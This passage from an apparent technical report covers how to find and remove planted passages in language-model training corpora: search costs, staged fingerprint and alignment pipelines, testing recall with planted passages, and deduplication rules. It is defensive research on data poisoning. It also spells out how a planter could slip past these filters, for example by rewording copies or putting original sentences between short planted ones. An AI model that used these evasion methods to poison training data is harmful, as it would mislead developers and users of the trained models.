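Computing the embeddings therefore takes about 1% as much compute as the training. On a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations a second, the embeddings would take about 560 hours, compared with 58,000 for training. The ratio depends on the sizes of the two models. If the embedding model also had 7 billion parameters, it would use two thirds as much compute as the training run.

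Comparing every pair of embeddings would then take nearly four times as much computing as the training, because the 20 billion windows form 2 × 10²⁰ pairs and each comparison takes about 770 operations. An approximate index avoids most of this work, but it misses some neighbours, so the search finds a smaller share of the planted passages.

### What a lower threshold costs

Searching for shorter passages requires more computing resources with some methods but not with others. A suffix array is the same size whatever the minimum passage length, because the program applies the minimum only when it reads the finished array. A searcher can try a minimum of 50 tokens, look at the results, and then try 30 without rebuilding the array.

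With winnowing, the searcher has to choose the guaranteed length before making the fingerprints. For runs of 10 tokens, the costs for a trillion tokens are as follows:

| Guaranteed length | Window | Share of hashes kept | Fingerprints | Storage with locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tokens | 41 | 4.8% | 48 billion | 0.8 TB |
| 30 tokens | 21 | 9.1% | 91 billion | 1.5 TB |
| 25 tokens | 16 | 11.8% | 118 billion | 1.9 TB |
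| 15 tokens | 6 | 28.6% | 286 billion | 4.6 TB |

Lowering the minimum passage length from 50 tokens to 25 uses about another terabyte of disk. That is a small amount of storage for a guarantee that covers the short passages in the brand experiment, so storage is not a reason to keep the 50-token minimum.

The minimum number of documents barely affects storage, but it greatly affects how much text someone has to judge. When Wang and colleagues counted repeated sentences, those that occurred more than 20 times made up 16.7% of the text, and those that occurred 2 to 4 times made up 23.9%. By subtraction, sentences that occurred 5 to 20 times made up another 16.5%. Lowering the minimum from 21 occurrences to 5 would therefore about double the flagged text. The number of distinct sentences would more than double, because each added sentence has fewer copies.

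A minimum of 16 documents is near the upper end of that range. A handful of pages could dominate what a model learns about an obscure subject, so someone worried about such a subject could apply a lower minimum to pages that mention it and keep 16 for the rest.

### A staged search

The 770 million pages form 3 × 10¹⁷ pairs. At a billion table entries a second, aligning them all would take about 9 million years on one processor core. Alignment becomes cheap once a simpler method has chosen the pairs:

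1. Remove documents that duplicate one another as wholes. Wang and colleagues cut a corpus of 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion with MinHash. A suffix array for what remained would take 8 TB instead of 50.
2. Count winnowed fingerprints across the whole corpus and keep those that occur in at least 16 documents. If a fifth of the 118 billion fingerprints pass, about 24 billion remain, in at most 1.5 billion groups.
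3. Join the groups that come from the same passage, so that the 13 or so from the planted paragraph become one candidate.
4. Build a small suffix array for each candidate's pages to find where the shared text begins and ends. For 250 pages it takes 2.6 megabytes.
5. Align one copy with the matching region of every other page, to measure how much each copy differs. For 250 pages that takes 249 alignments, or 3.6 million table entries.

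At the same speed, the last step would take about an hour for a million candidates of this size.

The first step doesn't hide planted text from the search as long as the developer searches and trains on the same reduced corpus, because a model can't learn from pages that the developer has removed.

Later stages can't recover passages that an earlier stage dropped. If the fingerprint count flags 90% of planted passages and the alignment step keeps 95% of those, the search finds 85.5%. The early thresholds should therefore be loose and the later ones strict, since a false alarm at the second step only adds a few million table entries to compute.

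Other pipelines use the fast first stage to shrink the corpus instead of choosing candidates. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper on a language model for manufacturing text, describes removing near-identical documents with MinHash and then comparing embeddings of the remaining documents, with long ones cut into 512-token chunks. Together, the two steps removed about 80% of the documents. In this design, a passage that MinHash fails to match still reaches the second stage. But the 130-token paragraph fills only about a quarter of a 512-token chunk, and in the toy model used earlier, two chunks that share only that paragraph would have a cosine similarity of 0.1.

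The five-step search finds nothing if every copy is a free paraphrase, because no fingerprint occurs often enough to reach the count threshold. One alternative is to embed the whole corpus, but searching only the pages that mention a particular name takes less compute. If a little-known product appears on 100,000 pages, those pages contain about 2.6 million windows, compared with 20 billion in the whole corpus, and a single GPU can compare every pair in under a minute. This works only for names that somebody has thought to check.

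An exact-match index can supply the pages. *Infini-gram mini* reports that counting the occurrences of a string takes 0.4 seconds or less for up to 10 bytes, and between 8 and 25 seconds for 1,000 bytes, depending on the corpus. That is fast enough for a shortlist, but a million candidates at 10 seconds each would take nearly four months if the program handled them one at a time.

### Testing the search with planted passages

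The calculations so far predict what a search should find. A tester can check those predictions by planting known passages in a copy of part of the corpus and running the whole search on it.

The tester writes passages whose wording occurs nowhere else, then inserts them into saved web pages before text extraction, as Graf and colleagues did with comments. Inserting them after extraction would hide failures that extraction causes, such as a line break in the middle of a sentence. The test copy must stay out of the training data, because training on it would poison the model.

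The passages should vary in at least three ways. For example, a test could use

- lengths of 25, 30, 50, 100 and 130 tokens
- 4, 16, 64 and 250 host pages
- exact copies, copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced, and full paraphrases.

That makes 60 combinations. The tester should also vary the passage's position, since the results of a sentence-by-sentence search can depend on whether the passage follows a short heading or sits in the middle of a paragraph.

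*Recall* is then the share of planted passages that the search flagged, and the tester should report it separately for each combination. Some results are predictable, so they can reveal mistakes. A suffix array for the whole sample, with a minimum of 30 tokens and 16 documents, should find every exact copy of a 50-token passage on 64 pages. If it misses one, there is a mistake, perhaps in the extraction or in how the program marks document boundaries.

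A sample is less useful for counting false alarms. In a random 1% of the corpus, a licence notice that appears on 1,000 pages will appear on only about ten, below the minimum of 16. Shards and overfull Bloom filters also cause more problems at full size. The most realistic test adds the altered pages to a copy of the entire corpus. Planting 300 passages for each of the 60 combinations would take about 1.5 million host pages, or 0.2% of the total.

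Testers also need separate passages for tuning the settings and for measuring the result, because settings will look better on the passages they were tuned on than on others. *LSHBloom* tuned each method on 24,000 documents and tested it on sets of 50,000. It made duplicates by extracting the same paper with different tools or by cutting off part of the text, and varied the share of duplicates from 10% to 90%.

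Every method's precision rose with the share of documents that contained planted text. So a test set in which half the documents contain planted text will produce far fewer false alarms per real find than a web corpus would.

Another approach is to compare every pair of documents in a small sample and use the result as the answer key. *FOLD* did this for 3 million web documents. Comparing every pair of MinHash signatures took five days, while the usual method with bands took two hours and found 92% of the same near-duplicates. The time needed to compare every pair grows with the square of the number of documents, so 770 million pages would take about 900 years.

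For larger collections, recall was measured against the banded method instead. That method is imperfect, so a program that finds 95% of the matches it finds may find less than 95% of all the matches that exist. Testing with planted passages avoids this problem because the tester knows where every copy is.

### Scoring partial matches

A search may flag only half of a passage, or include some of the host text. The organisers of the PAN competitions have used four measures that take this into account:

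- *Character precision* is the share of reported characters that belong to planted passages.
- *Character recall* is the share of planted characters that the program reported.
- *Granularity* is the average number of separate reports for each passage that the program found at least partly. The ideal is 1.
- *Plagdet* combines the other three into one score.

The formula for the combined score is

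plagdet = F / log₂(1 + granularity), where F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a tester plants a 600-character passage on each of three pages. On the first page, the program reports one 600-character stretch, 540 characters of which belong to the passage. On the second, it reports two separate 240-character stretches, both inside the passage. It finds nothing on the third, and elsewhere it wrongly reports a 120-character cookie notice.

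The program reported 600 + 480 + 120 = 1,200 characters, and 540 + 480 = 1,020 of them were planted. Precision is 1,020 / 1,200, or 85%. The three pages hold 1,800 planted characters, so recall is 1,020 / 1,800, or 57%. These give F = 0.68. The program made three reports for the two copies it found, so granularity is 1.5 and

plagdet = 0.68 / log₂(2.5) = 0.68 / 1.32 = 0.51.

If the program had joined the two stretches on the second page without adding any text, granularity would be 1 and the score would be 0.68.

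Another version of these measures averages over reports and passages instead of pooling all the characters. The four reports have precisions of 90%, 100%, 100% and 0%, which average 72.5%. This is lower than the pooled 85% because the short cookie notice counts as much as the longest correct report. Published scores are comparable only if they use the same version.

Plagdet is useful for comparing programs, but it is a poor main measure for a corpus search. The program in the example found two of three copies, and a searcher could use either to look up the third. A program that finds a fragment of every planted passage is more useful to a searcher than one that marks half of them perfectly and misses the rest, even if the second scores higher. The main result should be the share of passages that the search flagged at all, followed by the share of copies it located. Character scores matter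 most when a program will delete whatever it reports.

### What no misses in 300 trials establishes

Suppose the search flags all 300 passages in a test. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the search misses a share m of such passages, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰.

If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 trials is 4.9%. Higher miss rates make that result even less likely, so a tester who sees no misses can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, no misses in n trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. With a true miss rate of 0.3%, a test of 300 trials would still have no misses 41% of the time. A single miss in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

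Each trial of whether the search can discover a planted passage has to use a different passage. One passage on 300 pages is a single trial, because all its copies share the same length, wording and sentence breaks. If the program drops one copy for any of those reasons, it will probably drop them all.

Dividing the trials among too many combinations also weakens the result. If the tester splits 300 passages evenly among the 60 combinations above, each gets five. No misses in five trials rules out only miss rates above 45%. It is better to choose the few combinations that matter most and run 300 trials of each.

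Even then, the limit applies only to passages like the ones in the test. In the *LSHBloom* test, MinHash found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates, which were different versions of whole papers. With the usual settings, MinHash has practically no chance of matching two of the 250 host pages. The test could not have shown this weakness because it contained no host documents.

A planter can also choose the form of a passage after learning how developers search, for example by paraphrasing if the test used only exact copies, or by breaking the text into short lines if it used only ordinary paragraphs. The 1% limit assumes that the real passages resemble a random draw from the tested ones, but someone trying to avoid detection has a reason to make them different. A tester who reports a clean result should therefore state the lengths, numbers of copies, kinds of editing and positions that the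 test covered.

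## Telling a planted passage from ordinary repetition, and removing it

A search that finds the planted passage will also return millions of harmless ones. Sentences that occurred more than 20 times made up 16.7% of the text in the corpus Wang and colleagues studied. The same share of a trillion-token corpus would be about five million times as much text as 250 copies of the planted paragraph.

Frequent repeats are mostly boilerplate, but those with only a few copies include ordinary paragraphs, quotations, local reposts and text shared by different versions of a document. Among repeats with similar counts, Wang and colleagues found that the long ones were more often whole templates, disclaimers or large copied passages, and the short ones included titles and common phrases. A planted paragraph on 250 pages is a little unusual because it occurs as often as boilerplate but reads like ordinary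 prose.

### A million harmless groups for every planted one

Suppose a search returns 10 million groups of repeated text, 10 of them planted. A test that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless groups will flag about 100,000 of them. If the test also catches 9 of the 10 planted passages, only about one flag in 11,000 is correct. Spending a minute on each flag would take a person about ten months of full-time work.

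For half of the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless group in a million. No single sign of planting is that reliable, but several together might be. If three independent tests each catch 90% of planted passages and wrongly flag 1% of harmless groups, the number of groups that fail all three is

harmless: 10,000,000 × 0.01³ = 10,

planted: 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.

The list may be much longer than 17 passages, because in practice the tests won't be independent. For example, a notice that a popular website plugin inserts will appear on many sites, next to many subjects, and often all at once. If even one harmless group in a thousand fails all three tests for reasons like this, the list will have 10,000 entries, which is too many to read. It is safer to use the tests to rank the groups and then read from the top.

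### Unrelated sites and unrelated subjects

A passage that appears 250 times on one website is usually part of a menu, footer or product template. The same passage on 250 unrelated sites is more suspicious, but can have many innocent explanations. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) lists the largest groups of near-duplicate documents found while building a web corpus. One group came from more than 80 domains whose pages shared a notice about sports merchandise. Another contained a notice from a WordPress plugin that generates site maps. Each group had hundreds of thousands of documents.

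Counting domains can also hide a planted passage. Blogspot and WordPress are among the most common domains in RefinedWeb, and each hosts blogs by many people. A program that counts only the main domain would treat 250 of those blogs as one site. One person can also register 250 domains, so the searcher should check whether the sites share an owner, a server or a design.

The subjects of the host pages help distinguish a planted passage from ordinary repetition only when the passage itself has a subject. A cookie notice fits on any page, but a recommendation for a sleep tea looks out of place on pages about bridges, tax and football. Checking for this mismatch may take little extra work, since some pipelines already label pages by topic. The pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested does so to choose a quality threshold for each page.

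Real quotations tend to appear on pages about related subjects. For example, Penedo and colleagues show two pages that contain the same passage from Google's guidelines, and both are about redirecting visitors from one web page to another. A passage repeated across unrelated pages may therefore be planted, but advertisements also appear on unrelated pages. A planter can also avoid this sign entirely by writing all the host pages about the passage's subject, such as sleep.

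### Where the passage sits and when it arrived

Text extraction discards the page layout, so the searcher has to go back to the saved pages to see where a passage appeared. A passage that is always in the footer is probably boilerplate, and one that is mostly in comment sections was probably posted by people or programs. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on only 3.4% of pages. If a passage has 250 copies and 200 are in comments, that is very unlikely to be chance, because 250 randomly chosen pages would include only about 8 or 9 with comment sections. The passage may still be ordinary spam, which people post to attract customers or improve a site's search ranking.

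Graf and colleagues suggest several defences based on where text comes from. Text extractors could remove comments or filter them separately. Developers could flag pages that let anyone post without logging in, or give them less weight in training. Website operators could require logins, limit how quickly people can post, and use moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues tested none of these defences. Removing all comments would also remove useful discussions, and none of these measures would stop someone who publishes the host pages on their own sites.

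They also propose comparing saved versions of the same page from different crawls and flagging pages where new user-submitted text has appeared. This would be good evidence if, say, 200 old pages on unrelated sites gained the same paragraph between two crawls and otherwise stayed the same. But a software update can add a new notice to thousands of sites in the same month, and a planter can spread the postings over a year. New pages also can't be checked this way because they have no earlier version.

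The searcher has to make this comparison before deduplication discards the older versions. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes a corpus whose developers deduplicated each of 96 crawls separately. This can preserve several versions of a page, but it can also multiply the planted text. If all 250 host pages stay online through ten of those crawls, the corpus may contain 2,500 copies of the passage.

### Whether the text has a source and makes a claim

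Many long passages appear on unrelated sites because people copied them openly from a press release, licence, religious text or famous speech. A searcher can look for an older copy in books or earlier crawls and check whether the pages name the source. The searcher should also compare the full wording, since a planter could add an invented sentence to a real quotation.

A known source explains how the copies arose, but it doesn't make them harmless. A company could put a false claim about its product in a press release and get 250 sites to print it. A model would still train on 250 copies of the claim, even though the company had spread it openly.

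Another useful test is whether the passage makes a claim. Most boilerplate tells readers what they can click, buy or copy. A passage meant to change a model's output about a product or person usually has to assert something about that product or person. A language model could sort millions of groups this way. But ordinary advertising makes claims too. The repeated passages that Penedo and colleagues print include an estate agency's praise for its own property database and a shop's assurance that its dog bandana is made with love. The test would also miss a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted, which was a trigger followed by gibberish.

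None of these signs can prove what the author intended. An advertisement written for search engines may be identical to one written for language models. That uncertainty matters if the developer wants to accuse someone, but it matters much less when deciding what to train on, because a developer has little reason to keep 250 copies of either.

### Cutting the passage or dropping the page

Penedo and colleagues tested four ways of dealing with stretches of at least 50 tokens that appear more than once:

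- *Cut* removes every copy of the stretch and keeps the rest of the page.
- *Mask* leaves the stretch in place but doesn't train the model to predict it.
- *Drop any* removes every page that contains a repeated stretch.
- *Drop partial* removes a page only if repeated stretches make up more than 20% of it.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and averaged their scores on three tests of language and common sense. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the 250-page example, assuming one search covers all the pages and they contain no other repeated text.

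| Treatment | Average score | Planted copies the model learns to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deduplication | 43.51 | 250 |
| Mask | 45.84 | 0 |
| Cut | 47.24 | 0 |
| Drop any | 47.77 | 0 |
| Drop partial | 47.97 | 250 |

The rule with the highest score is the only one of the four that leaves every copy of the planted paragraph in place. It misses them because the paragraph fills only a tenth of each page. The differences between the last three rows are small and could be due to chance, but a developer who chose by score alone would pick this rule.

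Penedo and colleagues cut repeated passages out of pages because dropping the pages would have left them short of their target of five trillion tokens. For the full corpus, they split the crawls into 100 parts and searched each separately. If the 250 pages were spread randomly across those parts, about 20 copies would survive because they had no match in their own part. That is more than the 16 copies that left a clear trace in Hubble's larger corpus.

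Cutting can also damage the surrounding text. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes a Chinese and English model, removed similar lines from its Chinese data instead of cutting identical stretches. Text extraction often loses a word or two, so two copies of a passage differ slightly, and cutting only the identical stretches leaves stray words that make the page hard to read. An edited planted passage would cause the same problem, so a searcher who finds one should align the copies first and then remove the whole region, including the changed words.

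Once a passage is judged to be planted, the best remedy depends on who wrote the host page. If the passage is a comment on someone else's article, the developer can cut the comment and keep the article. If the planter wrote the whole page, dropping the page is better, because the rest may make the same claim in other words. Dropping all 250 pages would remove 325,000 tokens, or about one three-millionth of the corpus. The developer should also keep a record of the passage and search for it in later crawls, since the pages will probably still be online.

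### Keeping one copy or a few

Nobody can read all 10 million groups, so developers need an automatic rule for the ones they don't read. The simplest rule is to keep one copy of each repeated text. If the passage was copied word for word, this is nearly as good as removing it, because a single copy left almost no trace in the Hubble models. But if someone has edited every sentence differently on each page, a program that compares only exact hashes will keep all 250 copies.

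Wang and colleagues compared keeping one copy with more lenient rules. They applied each rule to an educational web corpus, trained a model on about 295 billion tokens from each version, and averaged the scores on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Treatment | Tokens left | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| Document MinHash | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
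| MinHash, then keep one copy of each repeated sentence or line | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays within shards | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the rule from Wang and colleagues | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |

Their own rule did best of these five, though they call its lead over suffix arrays modest. Keeping one copy removed the most text and scored 0.76 points below their rule, but above MinHash alone.

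*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports worse results with similar rules. Keeping one copy of each repeated line, or of each repeated run of three lines, removed between 78% and 85% of the tokens, and models trained on the rest did worse than models trained on the corpus before this step. The results may differ because FineWeb still contained copies of the same pages from different crawls, so removing repeated lines would have stripped most of the text from many good pages. Wang and colleagues had already removed near-duplicate documents from the whole corpus, and keeping one copy then removed only about a fifth of what was left.

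### How many copies the adaptive rule keeps

The rule from Wang and colleagues keeps more copies of short, rare repeats and fewer of long or common ones. They based it on their formula for how many copies survive when a developer searches N shards separately, because such a search spares most rare repeats. For a text with C copies, the rule starts from

g = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1),

where N is no longer a real number of shards but a setting that controls how lenient the rule is. They used N = 100/3, so 1 − 1/N is 0.97. They then reduced the number for longer texts. If L is the length in characters, the weight is

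α = 1 − L/512, or 0 if L is more than 512,

and the number of copies to keep is

T = 1 + (g − 1) × α, rounded up.

For 250 copies of a 600-character passage, α is 0 and the rule keeps one. For 20 copies of a 300-character passage, g is 11.2 and α is 0.41, so T is 5.2 and the rule keeps six. The formula gives these results for other cases:

| Copies in the corpus | Kept at 100 characters | Kept at 300 characters | Kept at 600 characters |
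| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 250 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The program applies the formula to sentences and lines, not to whole passages, so the figure of six is right only if the 300-character passage is a single sentence. If the passage is three sentences of 100 characters each, the program keeps ten copies of each sentence. The program would also split the 600-character paragraph into sentences, but with 250 copies it would still keep only one of each.

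The program also deletes surplus text only in unbroken runs of at least 100 characters, to avoid leaving a page full of small gaps. A planted sentence of 90 characters with original sentences on either side would therefore survive on all 250 pages. A planter could keep a whole passage by putting an original sentence after each short planted one. Shilov and colleagues found that a passage broken up in a similar way, into pieces of 20 tokens (about 80 characters), still counted for 0.70 of an exact copy.

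A planter can also get around the rule by rewording the passage. Suppose the planter writes eight versions of a paragraph of 100-character sentences, changing a word or two in every sentence, and puts each version on about 31 pages. The program counts each version separately and keeps 11 copies of each, so 88 copies remain instead of one. The planter has to change words, because the program ignores differences in numbers.

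### Why benchmark scores are a poor guide to security

Wang and colleagues designed their rule to produce better models from ordinary web text. Their tests measured that and could not have shown whether the rule removes planted text. Removing 32,500 tokens from a trillion has no visible effect on a general knowledge score, even if those tokens are the only reason a model recommends a particular tea. The FineWeb developers didn't train separate models to test filtering rules that removed less than 0.5% of the tokens, and 0.5% is about 150,000 times the planted paragraph's share.

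Choosing deduplication rules by the model's scores can also favour rules that leave planted text in place. For one crawl from 2013, *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the 10% of text left after deduplication across all crawls was worse than the 90% removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Its developers suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of duplicate documents, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. Their finding concerns whole documents, but the rule from Wang and colleagues is similarly lenient with rare sentences. Sparing small groups may therefore improve the model while leaving in passages repeated just often enough for it to memorise.

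Some developers consider repetition a reason to train on a document more often. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates and records the group's size, so that its developers could experiment with repeating documents based on that size. This may be sensible if people tend to copy good pages. But under such a scheme, someone could make a model train more often on a host page by publishing more copies of it.

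A rule meant for security should limit how many copies of a suspicious passage remain in the entire corpus, counting edited versions as copies. A limit of three would be below the four copies at which Hubble's larger model began to show a faint trace. A developer could apply the limit only to passages that make a claim and appear on several unrelated sites, and treat other repeated text with whichever rule gives the best scores. Keeping only one copy of everything lowered scores by less than a point for Wang and colleagues, so a strict limit on a small part of the text should lower them very little. A developer who tests the search with planted passages can also check this limit by counting the copies left after cleaning.
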